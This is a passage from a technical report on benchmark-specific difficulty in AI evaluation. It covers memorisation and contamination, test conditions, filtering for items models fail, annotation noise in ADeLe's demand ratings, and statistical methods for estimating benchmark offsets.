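The matching worked well by three measures. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which either predate GSM8K's release or were trained only on older data, did about equally well on both.

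Even so, some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time had little or none. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that memorisation partly explains the gap. In the central equation, GSM8K had a negative model-specific offset for Phi and Mistral models and no large offset shared by all models.

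*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap could also come from imperfect matching or from overfitting to GSM8K's style. It proposes checking whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets apart. If one can, the sets still differ in some way.

Later studies that changed existing problems instead of commissioning new ones also found uneven effects. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), changing the numbers in GSM8K problems produced a gap in logical errors of 6% for Gemma 2 2B, about 1% for GPT-4o and −2% for Llama 3.2 3B. Small gaps may be noise. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of GSM8K variants, and finds a significant effect in 40% of the models tested. Phi-2's fall from 60% to 40% is clear evidence of a difference, but an instruction-tuned Gemma 7B's fall from 31% to 23% was no longer significant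 after correction for multiple tests.

The age of a benchmark also seems to matter. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites problems without changing their answers. After rewriting, accuracy fell by about 5% on part of BIG-Bench Hard (2022), hardly at all on LogicBench (mid-2024), and not at all on NLR-BIRD (November 2025). Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the three benchmarks also differ in content.

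More direct tests have models reproduce benchmark text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cautions that some endings are predictable without memorisation, but still finds a signal specific to Qwen2.5 when comparing it with other model families. The problem also affects newer models and MMLU-Pro, one of ADeLe's main sources. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can guess the wording of a hidden answer option. All three did so more often on existing benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro's machine-learning questions, than on newly generated ones.

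None of these tests measures how much memorisation changes a score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this in an experiment with programming tasks whose answers depended on private facts. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, or 0.17 to 0.51 in log-odds. The effect depended on both model and subject, as Gemma 4 31B gained more on database queries and Mistral 7B gained more on Python. It persisted after changes to the tasks' wording and structure, so a model that memorised a benchmark can still have an advantage on a rewritten version. The effect may differ in size on ordinary benchmarks, because these tasks were impossible to solve by reasoning.

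Comparing a model's scores before and after training on test questions can help separate memorisation from unequal difficulty. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 new ones, a gap of 26 points. The gap was already about 10 points before this training. Attributing that earlier gap to unequal difficulty leaves about 16 points for memorisation. This split is rough because, with so few questions, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about six points, and the model's original training may have included the public questions.

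Memorisation can also hide faulty scoring. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. Memorisation raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a benchmark with an offset near zero may still have both problems.

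### Test conditions

Models can fail tasks within their ability because of the prompt, a limit on output length or the software that runs the models. When testing models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues raised the output limit from the default 256 tokens (short chunks of text) to 1,000 because the default cut some models off before they finished reasoning.

In ADeLe, the output limit was 16,384 tokens for OpenAI's o1 models and the distilled DeepSeek models, and 2,000 for the other nine models. A benchmark whose problems need long written reasoning could be harder for those nine than another benchmark with the same demand ratings. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar phrasings of a question can also lead to different answers, but would normally get the same ratings.

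Agents can fail without producing any answer. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) counts such runs as failures, and they made up 10% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 7% for GPT-5.5. The overall success rates were 60.5% and 65.8%. Excluding runs without output raises them to about 67% and 71% and shrinks GPT-5.5's lead from 5.3 points to about 3.5. Some of the missing outputs may be due to hard tasks and others to the agent software, which can itself change scores.

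Test conditions usually make a benchmark harder, mainly for models that run into a limit. They can also change the effect of memorisation. In experiments with small models, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that greater randomness in sampling and longer solutions lowered scores most for models that had trained on the test. Sampling also varied in ADeLe, which used a temperature of 1 for the o1 models and 0 for most others.

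### Items kept because models failed them

Some benchmark builders test candidate questions on existing models and keep the ones that the models get wrong. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam questions with images, the builders began with 68,214 verified questions. They removed duplicates and then every question that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466.

Keeping only the items that a model fails creates an offset, because a failure is evidence of difficulty beyond the ratings. Suppose that 200 items have the same demand profile, but a model has a 90% chance of solving each item in one half and a 30% chance in the other, because of features that nobody rated. Its average success rate is 60%. Keeping only its failures leaves about 10 of the easier items and 70 of the harder ones. Another model with the same chances on each item would solve 37.5% of these, which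 is 0.92 lower in log-odds than 60%. The demand profile has not changed, so a predictor fitted to the original items would still forecast 60%.

The size of the offset depends on how similar the other model is to the one used for filtering. If different items were hard for it, its success rate would stay near 60%. The offset therefore tends to be largest for the models used for filtering and those closely related to them. Chance also affects the offset, since a model may solve on a second attempt an item it failed on the first.

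Filtering for items that models fail can also collect items with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of keys are wrong and a model solves 80% of the other items. It fails 24% of all items, and wrong keys account for 21% of those failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 32% of the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, had no correct label among the accepted answers, compared with 11.1% in ImageNet itself. But the rate was only 10% in ImageNet-A, another set of images that models had failed, so filtering does not always increase the share of wrong keys.

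Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions introduced by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in a paper of the same name, shows both effects of filtering. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a research company, and notes that experts had spent only a few minutes checking each question. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the benchmark, the scores of eight models rose by an average of 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the previously faulty items.

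### ADeLe's entry rule and quality filters

ADeLe selected benchmarks by score, although it did not select individual items by whether models failed them. To avoid including too many trivial items, Zhou and colleagues admitted a benchmark only if state-of-the-art models, at about the level of GPT-4, scored below 75% on it. Models can score below 75% because a benchmark's demands are high or because it is harder than its demands imply, and the rule admits both kinds of benchmark.

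The effect is strongest where demands are low. If three hypothetical benchmarks have demands that imply a score of 80% and offsets of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, their actual scores are 87%, 80% and 71%, and only the hardest is admitted. If their demands instead imply 50%, the scores are 62%, 50% and 38%, and all three are admitted. The average offset among the admitted benchmarks is therefore 0.5 at low demand and zero at high demand.

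A predictor trained on this collection would overestimate how hard low-demand items usually are. It would then underpredict performance on an easy benchmark that had not gone through the same selection. The error would be hard to see within the collection, because the predictor would attribute the extra difficulty to the demands. The low-demand benchmarks Date Arithmetic and TimeDial are natural places to look for it. The concern is weaker if Zhou and colleagues applied the threshold to TimeBench, the source of both benchmarks, as a whole.

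Other entry rules reduce the risk of an offset. Questions had to have an objective answer that a language model could check, and multiple-choice questions needed at least four options. Zhou and colleagues excluded benchmarks whose source papers disclosed AI-generated content, and they required near-perfect answer keys where the papers reported the keys' quality.

They then filtered the items in two main steps. GPT-4o rated each item from 1 to 5 for the accuracy of its answer key, its objectivity and its clarity. They removed every item that scored 1 on any criterion, which cut the battery by 16%, from 21,996 items to 18,462. A human judge reviewed 50 of the lowest-scoring items for each criterion. For answer keys, the judge agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was uncertain about 62%.

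Missing or unusable annotations eliminated another 0.9% of items. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded GPT-4o's answers. Removing the roughly 12% of items on which the two graders did not give the same clear verdict of right or wrong left 16,108 items. A manual check of 100 gradings across all the models found 98% correct, but the sample averaged only five per benchmark.

These filters probably removed many faulty items, but they depend on GPT-4o, one of the 15 models under test. GPT-4o may be more likely to mark an answer key as wrong when it would have given a different answer. The first filter could then have removed some valid items that GPT-4o would fail, making the remaining ones easier for it than their ratings imply. The filters also affected benchmarks unevenly. The battery lost 27% of its items overall, but Date Arithmetic kept 493 of at most 500.

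### What atypicality, volume and unguessability cover

ADeLe's atypicality rating addresses memorisation, its volume rating addresses tasks that combine many simple steps, and its unguessability rating addresses multiple-choice formats. Together, these three ratings are quite informative. In predicting GPT-4o's performance on new items from the same benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.809 from these three alone, 0.871 from the other 16 inputs and 0.881 from all 19.

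They take this as evidence that contamination and test format explain much of the success of AI models. But atypicality and volume correlate strongly with the other demands, so they may predict failure partly because unusual and long questions also tend to require more knowledge and reasoning.

GPT-4o rated atypicality without access to any model's training data. An AI model's forest can learn that familiar-looking items are especially easy for that model, but it can't distinguish a memorised item from an unseen one with the same ratings. A question that was new when GPT-4o rated it may also be in the training data of later models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that contamination of MMLU was greatest in science and mathematics, so even one benchmark may need different corrections for different subjects.

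The Volume scale does not measure how many tokens a model needs or how many steps an agent must complete without a software failure. The Unguessability scale does not detect a badly written multiple-choice option that gives the answer away. Neither these scales nor Atypicality account for incorrect answer keys, overly strict tests, or the selection of questions because models failed them.

The causes leave different traces in test results, although one benchmark can have several at once.

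| Cause | Usual effect at equal demands | Models most affected | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand with no rubric | Harder | Models weak in that skill | The offset shrinks once raters score the missing demand |
| Wrong keys or overly strict tests | Harder | Strong models, in log-odds | Scores level off below 100%, and experts accept answers marked wrong |
| Lenient grading | Easier | Models with convincing wrong answers | Experts reject answers marked right |
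| Memorised items | Easier | Models that trained on the items | Some models do worse on matched new items, while others do not |
| Restrictive test conditions | Harder | Models that run into a limit | Answers are missing or cut off, and scores change with the settings |
| Items kept because models failed them | Harder | The filtering models and their relatives | Rejected items from the same pool are easier at equal demands |
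| Benchmarks admitted only below a score threshold | Harder, mainly at low demands | Models similar to those behind the threshold | Forecasts are too low for easy benchmarks outside the collection |

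## How annotation errors can create an apparent benchmark difference

Two benchmarks that are equally hard at the same true demands can look unequally hard at the same demand ratings. This happens whenever the ratings contain random error and the benchmarks differ in their average demands. Here, an item's true demand is the level it would receive, on a scale that allows fractions, if someone applied the rubric without error.

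Suppose benchmark A has 60 items at true level 2 and 20 at level 3, while benchmark B has 20 items at level 3 and 60 at level 4. An annotator rates 80% of the items at each level correctly, 10% one level too high and 10% one level too low. The annotator therefore rates 22 items in each benchmark as level 3. In both benchmarks, 16 of these are true level-3 items, but the other six are overrated level-2 items in A and underrated level-4 items in B. The average true level of the 22 items is 2.73 in A and 3.27 in B. An AI model will therefore do worse on the items rated 3 in B than on those in A, even though B's items are no harder than their true demands imply.

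### Kelley's formula

Test designers face the same problem when they estimate a student's true score from one imperfect test. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give the standard solution, which they credit to Kelley's work of 1947. Applied to demand ratings, it is:

expected true demand = ρ × annotated level + (1 − ρ) × benchmark mean

Here ρ is the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance within a benchmark that comes from real differences between items:

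ρ = variance of true demands / (variance of true demands + variance of errors)

This ratio is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of true demand from the rating, and the line passes through the benchmark's mean. The ratings are perfect if ρ is 1 and contain no information if ρ is 0, in which case the best estimate for every item is the mean. The formula assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true demand.

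Take two benchmarks with mean demands of 2 and 4, a reliability of 0.8, and items with a rating of 3 in both:

- Benchmark A: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8
- Benchmark B: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2

If each level of true demand lowers a model's log-odds of success by 1.2, the difference of 0.4 levels makes B look 0.48 harder. A model with a 50% chance at true level 3 would solve about 56% of these items in A and 44% in B. The annotated level cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the false offset is the same at every level:

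false offset = log-odds per level × (1 − ρ) × difference in benchmark means

The table applies this formula with 1.2 log-odds per level.

| Difference in benchmark means | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 level | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 2 levels | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 3 levels | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.44 |

Noise in the ratings always makes the benchmark with the higher average demands look harder. This gives a rough check on whether noise could explain an observed gap, such as SciBench's extra difficulty of 0.98 over OmniMath in the earlier invented example. If OmniMath has the higher average demands, noise would make OmniMath look harder, so it could hide part of the gap but not produce it.

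Adding more items or AI models makes the estimate of the offset more precise, but the estimate converges on 0.48 instead of zero. Because the error is in the ratings, it affects every model whose success depends on the demand, so it looks like a shared benchmark offset.

Adding the benchmark's name to a regression does not solve the problem either. Kenny explains in *Standard Formulation* that measurement error in one causal variable biases the estimated effects of the other variables as well as its own. In the worked example, a regression on the annotated level and the benchmark's name would give an estimated fall in log-odds of 0.96 per level instead of 1.2, and an estimated benchmark effect of 0.48. A model that includes the rating error can avoid this bias, given a good estimate of ρ.

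Psychologists have long known about this effect. Thorndike (1942) compared children aged 8 and 9 with children aged 12 and 13. The older children had the higher average vocabulary score (4.41 against 4.09) when he matched the groups on mental age, and the higher mental age (11.46 against 10.59) when he matched them on vocabulary. This happens because each group's scores regress towards its own mean, and the older group's mean is higher. Wainer (2000) illustrates the same point with two overlapping score distributions. If a person from each group has the same observed score, the best estimates of their true scores differ.

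### Reliability differs between benchmarks

The worked example gives both benchmarks the same reliability, but ρ depends on the spread of the items' true demands as well as the quality of the annotator. Suppose the annotator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 levels everywhere. In a benchmark whose true demands have a standard deviation of 1, ρ is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. In a narrower benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.5, ρ is 0.5, because half of the variance in the ratings is error.

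The false offset then varies with the annotated level. Suppose benchmark A has a mean of 2 and a reliability of 0.8, while B has a mean of 4 and a reliability of 0.5. Items rated 3 have an expected true level of 2.8 in A and 3.5 in B, which makes B look 0.84 harder. The false offset is 1.2 at a rating of 2 and 0.48 at a rating of 4. An analyst could easily mistake this variation for a real difference in how quickly success falls with demand.

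ADeLe has 18 rated demands, and each can contribute to a false offset. If the errors are independent and the true demands are uncorrelated within each benchmark, the contributions add up. For example, if two scales each lower log-odds by 0.6 per level and have a reliability of 0.8, and the benchmarks' means are two levels apart on both, each scale contributes 0.24, for a total of 0.48. The contributions partly cancel if one benchmark has the higher mean on one scale and the lower mean on the other. Correlated demands can reduce the total, because a rating on one scale then also helps predict the true level on another.

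### Random noise, coarse levels and biased ratings

Random noise is the part of the error that changes when the same annotator rates the same item again. Averaging several ratings reduces it. With *k* ratings per item and independent errors, the reliability of the average is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging four ratings raises reliability from 0.8 to 0.94, which shrinks the false offset in the worked example from 0.48 to 0.14. But averaging does not reduce errors that look random across items yet recur on every attempt, such as when an annotator misreads a particular question the same way each time. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so repeating the same prompt would mostly reproduce the same mistakes.

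Changing something irrelevant is a better way to reveal unstable ratings. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. The two sets of ratings agreed closely on most scales, averaging 0.92 on the agreement index they used for human raters, but agreement was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge. High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because GPT-4o could make the same mistake both times.

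Coarse levels cause errors even if the annotator's judgement is perfect. The ADeLe prompt requires a whole number, so a rating of 3 might cover true demands from 2.5 to 3.5. Items rated 3 will tend to lie lower in that range in a benchmark of mostly easier items than in one of mostly harder items. If true demands are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both benchmarks, and means of 2 in the easier one and 4 in the harder one, the items that round to 3 have average true levels of 2.92 and 3.08 respectively. At 1.2 log-odds per level, rounding alone creates a false offset of 0.19 log-odds between the benchmarks.

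The problem can be worse at the top of the scale, where level 5 includes everything above it. Two benchmarks could both have items rated 5 for quantitative reasoning, with true levels that average 5.2 in one and 6 in the other. The second would look 0.96 harder. Repeated ratings don't help, since an item at 6 gets a 5 every time. Lower on the scale, averaging repeated ratings can recover fractional levels only for borderline items on which the annotator's ratings vary.

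An annotator may also rate a benchmark's items too high or too low because of their style. Suppose it mistakes formal notation for difficulty and rates every item in a benchmark half a level too high. The items are then easier than their ratings imply, and the benchmark gets a false offset of −0.6. Unlike noise, this bias can act in either direction, even when the benchmarks have the same average demands. Repeating the ratings with the same annotator makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Using a different annotator can reveal the bias, unless that annotator shares it.

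Examples from Zhou and colleagues show that individual errors can be large. GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at 4 for applied-science knowledge, where the human consensus was 0, and a problem about the heat capacity of sulphur dioxide at 4 on the same scale, where the consensus was 2. Zhou and colleagues report no items that GPT-4o rated two or more levels below the consensus, so its large errors seem to be mainly overratings. Three of the six overrated items they print have ten answer options, the format of MMLU-Pro. Six hand-picked examples are far too few to show that GPT-4o overrated MMLU-Pro in general, but if it did, the benchmark would look easier than its ratings imply.

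### What ADeLe's agreement figures establish

The table gives the agreement figures from Zhou and colleagues. The human column compares the raters before they discussed their differences. The next two columns compare a language model with the consensus the raters then reached, and the last compares GPT-4o's ratings before and after the answer options were shuffled.

| Scale | Between humans | GPT-4o and consensus | DeepSeek-V3 and consensus | GPT-4o after shuffling |
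|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Verbal expression | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Identifying relevant information | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Critical thinking processes | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
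| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
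| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Atypicality | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Volume | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

These numbers are values of an index called r_WG, which compares the disagreement between raters with what random ratings would produce:

r_WG = 1 − (observed variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

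Random choices among six levels have a variance of 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a sample variance of 0.5, which gives an index of 0.83. An annotator that rated every item exactly one level too high would therefore score well above the 0.7 threshold. If it did this for only one benchmark, that benchmark would look 1.2 easier than its ratings imply, and the error would barely affect the overall index.

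Using 0.86 as ρ in Kelley's formula would also be a mistake, because the index measures disagreement against random ratings, whereas ρ measures error against the real spread of demands within a benchmark. An r_WG of 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels between GPT-4o and the consensus. If the consensus were always right and GPT-4o's errors were random, ρ would be about 0.55 in a benchmark whose true demands have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.83 in one with a standard deviation of 2. For two benchmarks with means two levels apart, the corresponding false offsets are about 1.1 and 0.4.

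The human consensus can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute the initial disagreements to misread terms, cultural differences, tiredness and questions beyond the raters' expertise. Lack of expertise matters most for benchmarks of specialist questions, where GPT-4o and the raters could both be wrong.

The published figures give agreement for each scale but not for each benchmark. With about three items per benchmark on each scale and a typical difference of 0.9 levels, the average error for a benchmark has a standard error of about 0.5 levels, or 0.6 in log-odds. Reducing that standard error to 0.1 levels would take about 80 items per benchmark on each scale.

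Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's differences from the consensus were related to its failures on the same items. The correlations averaged −0.06, which they interpret as little to no association. However, the correlations ranged from −0.35 for attention and scan to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items per scale, a correlation due to chance alone would usually be within about 0.28 of zero, and five of the 18 fall outside that range.

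Switching annotators had little effect on forecasts. The average AUROC on new items from the same benchmarks was 0.835 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings and 0.838 with GPT-4o's. It was still 0.803 with ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model whose agreement with the consensus averaged 0.74. These results show that the ratings contain a signal that doesn't depend on one annotator. But they are weak evidence against bias towards a benchmark's style, because two language models may share that bias and a random forest trained on biased ratings can learn to compensate for it within the same benchmarks.

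### The ImageNet replication

An example from image recognition shows how large the effect of noisy matching can be. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the process behind ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers. They collected candidate images from Flickr and showed each one to at least ten paid online workers, who selected the images that matched a given label. They used the share of workers who selected an image, called its selection frequency, to measure how easy the image was to recognise. For each label, they then chose ten candidates whose selection frequencies matched the distribution in ImageNet.

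The average selection frequency was 0.73 in the new set and 0.71 in the original, so the two sets appeared well matched. Yet the classifiers' accuracy was on average 11.8 percentage points lower on the new set. ResNet-152, a widely used classifier, dropped from 78.3% to 67.0%, or 0.58 in log-odds. Recht and colleagues considered overfitting to the old test set an unlikely cause, because the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed and the better ones lost slightly less. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In two other versions of the new test set, with average selection frequencies of 0.85 and 0.93, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than on the original, respectively, so the results were sensitive to the matching variable.

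*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traces much of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. It compares the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins have the same results as the trick coins but still have only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip. Likewise, the Flickr candidates were probably harder to recognise on average than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a quality filter. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet image.

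Their simplified model of this process has the same structure as Kelley's formula. With one illustrative choice of distributions and 10 workers per image, 71% of the "matched" set follows the original distribution and 29% follows the unfiltered candidates' distribution. With 40 workers, the shares are 91% and 9%.

To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image, with old and new images mixed together. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, though apparently matched, was harder to recognise. Adjusting for the new measurements reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced it to 4.6. Modelling the noise explicitly reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. By that estimate,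 noisy matching accounted for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%.

They found the same effect in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the noise explanation predicts. Rounding seems to have mattered less, even though the original team matched images in broad bins of selection frequency.

The remaining 3.6 points could reflect a real difference between the test sets or errors that adding more workers doesn't remove. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their model doesn't account for some workers selecting more images than others regardless of what they are shown. ImageNet's images had also passed two rounds of judgement, years apart and possibly by different criteria, while the new images had passed only the later one.

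## How to test for benchmark-specific difficulty

A test for benchmark offsets needs the result of every attempt at every item, because average scores cannot separate an offset from high demands. The data should form a table with one row per attempt, listing the AI model, the item, its task, benchmark and source paper, its demand ratings, the test conditions, and whether the model succeeded.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing such results should be standard practice. It introduces OpenEval, a repository of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. OpenEval stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received, so a reader can tell whether two results for the same item come from the same test conditions. To test for benchmark-specific difficulty with OpenEval, a reader would have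 to add the demand ratings, which takes 18 annotations per item with the ADeLe rubrics.

### Step 1: Check that the benchmarks overlap

Two benchmarks can be compared at equal demands only if they contain items with similar demand profiles. Exact matches are too rare to rely on, since 18 ratings from 0 to 5 allow about 100 trillion profiles. A more practical way to check for similar profiles is to train a classifier to predict an item's benchmark from its demand ratings and unguessability, and test it on other items. In ADeLe, a classifier that always predicted "MMLU-Pro" would be right for a third of the items. Averaging the per-benchmark accuracies is better, since that classifier would then score only 5%.

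To compare two benchmarks, such as SciBench and OmniMath, an evaluator should train the classifier on those two alone, with equal weight on each. The classifier then estimates the probability that each item comes from SciBench. An item with a probability near 0 or 1 has no real counterpart in the other benchmark. One reasonable rule is to keep items between 0.1 and 0.9 and report how many remain. If very few remain, the data cannot support a comparison.

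Many ADeLe items have similar profiles, but items that resemble each other may mostly come from the same benchmark. To make a shorter version of the battery, Zhou and colleagues measured each item's average squared distance from its ten nearest neighbours. They deleted 90% of the items for which this distance was below 0.21. This removed 62% of the battery, so about two thirds of all items must have had close neighbours. The same calculation could show how many of those neighbours come from other benchmarks.

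If the classifier succeeds, a flexible predictor may be using the ratings to learn each benchmark's offset, and its errors will then depend on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose a model solves 80% of benchmark A's items and 60% of benchmark B's items at the same ratings. A random forest that puts equal numbers of both in one group will forecast 70%, which is ten points off for each. If 90% of the group comes from A, the forecast is 78%, which is two points too low for A's items and 18 too high for B's, but the average error per item is only 3.6 points. If the whole group comes from A, the error is zero, even though the offset between the benchmarks is still 20 points.

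### Step 2: Add benchmark terms one at a time

The second step is to fit four models of increasing complexity, using the terms of the central equation:

1. Demands only: log-odds = f_m(demands) − u_i
2. Shared offsets: log-odds = f_m(demands) − δ_b − u_i
3. Model-specific offsets: log-odds = f_m(demands) − δ_b − γ_mb − u_i
4. Different slopes: log-odds = f_m(demands) − δ_b − γ_mb − λ_b D_i − u_i

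In the last model, D_i is the item's overall difficulty implied by its ratings, with zero at the middle of the range where the benchmarks overlap. If λ_b is positive, success falls faster as demand rises on benchmark *b* than on the other benchmarks. The terms u_i, δ_b, γ_mb and λ_b each have a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a spread estimated in the fit.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides a template. It analyses 29,923 attempts by AI agents on nine benchmarks, using a log-odds model with terms for the benchmark, the item within it, the AI model, the combination of AI model and benchmark, and the scaffold (the software through which an AI model uses tools). The log-odds model has no demand ratings, so its benchmark term measures total difficulty. Adding ratings would turn that term into an offset. If the standard deviation between benchmarks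 were 1.0 without ratings and 0.3 with them, the ratings would account for 91% of the variance between benchmarks.

This kind of analysis also requires benchmarks to be connected by AI models that attempted more than one of them. Hardy and colleagues warn that if two groups of benchmarks are unconnected, a Bayesian prior can still produce an estimate of the difference between them, even though the data contain no information about it. ADeLe does not have this problem, because all 15 models attempted every item. The problem could arise in OpenEval, where the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

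The four models should be compared on items left out of the fitting. All AI models' answers to an item should be left out together, because a new item has no answers from which to estimate its difficulty. Log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result), is a suitable measure, and lower is better. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a similar comparison on HarmBench, a set of prompts that request harmful or copyrighted content, where refusing counts as success. The best model with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322, and a model with a separate ability for each of three prompt types had 0.258. However, that comparison left out individual answers, so the fitting data still included other AI models' answers to the same prompts.

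The form chosen for f_m can create a false offset or hide a real one. Suppose that a model's log-odds of success are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 3, regardless of benchmark. If A has only items at levels 1 and 2 and B has only items at level 3, a straight line fitted to A's results predicts log-odds of 1 at level 3. B then appears one unit harder than its demands imply, because the line misses the steeper drop between levels 2 and 3. A random forest avoids this error but may absorb a real offset, as in step 1. A reasonable compromise is to give each level of each demand its own effect, add these effects, and estimate them together with the offsets.

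A good fit to benchmark averages is not evidence that the demands explain them. ADeLe has 20 benchmarks, and a weighted sum of its 18 demands and unguessability has 20 adjustable numbers (19 weights and a constant), so it can usually reproduce any 20 averages exactly, whatever the true offsets are. Only differences between items within benchmarks can show whether the weights are right.

Leaving out the item residuals u_i leads to false positives, because an unusually hard item lowers the scores of all the AI models that attempt it. Suppose two benchmarks have the same number of items and no offset, and the item residuals have a standard deviation of 1. If 15 equally able models each solve about half of the items, an analysis that treats all attempts as independent will underestimate the variance of the gap between the benchmarks by a factor of 3.4. A test designed to have a 5% false positive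 rate will then have a rate of about 29%, or about 65% with 100 models. Adding items does not lower these rates, because the true and estimated variances shrink together.

### Step 3: Hold out each benchmark and keep the sign of the error

For the third step, the predictor is fitted without one benchmark and then used to forecast results on it, and this is repeated for every benchmark. The main result is a signed error:

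signed error = average forecast − observed success rate

A positive value means the benchmark was harder than forecast. Suppose two benchmarks of equal size have forecasts of 60% for every item, but their actual success rates are 75% and 45%. The pooled calibration error is zero because the two errors cancel, but the signed errors are −15 and +15 percentage points. In log-odds, the first benchmark is 0.69 easier than forecast and the second is 0.61 harder, a difference of 1.30. Zhou and colleagues report one calibration error for each AI model on held-out benchmarks, and a low value does not rule out errors like these.

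The uncertainty of a signed error should come from resampling items, with each item's results kept together. It is also worth reporting the error separately for items with and without counterparts in the other benchmarks. A large error confined to items without counterparts may only mean that the predictor extrapolated badly. A further check is to fit a line to the held-out results:

actual log-odds = a + c × forecast log-odds

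With c fixed at 1, −a estimates the offset. If c is estimated instead and exceeds 1, success falls faster than forecast as items get harder, which suggests a difference in slope.

Holding out each of ADeLe's nine source papers in turn is a stricter test than holding out one benchmark at a time. The six TimeBench benchmarks, for example, come from one paper and may share a style and scoring method. Holding out only TimeDial leaves the other five in the fitting data, so TimeDial's signed error could be small even if TimeBench as a whole had a large offset.

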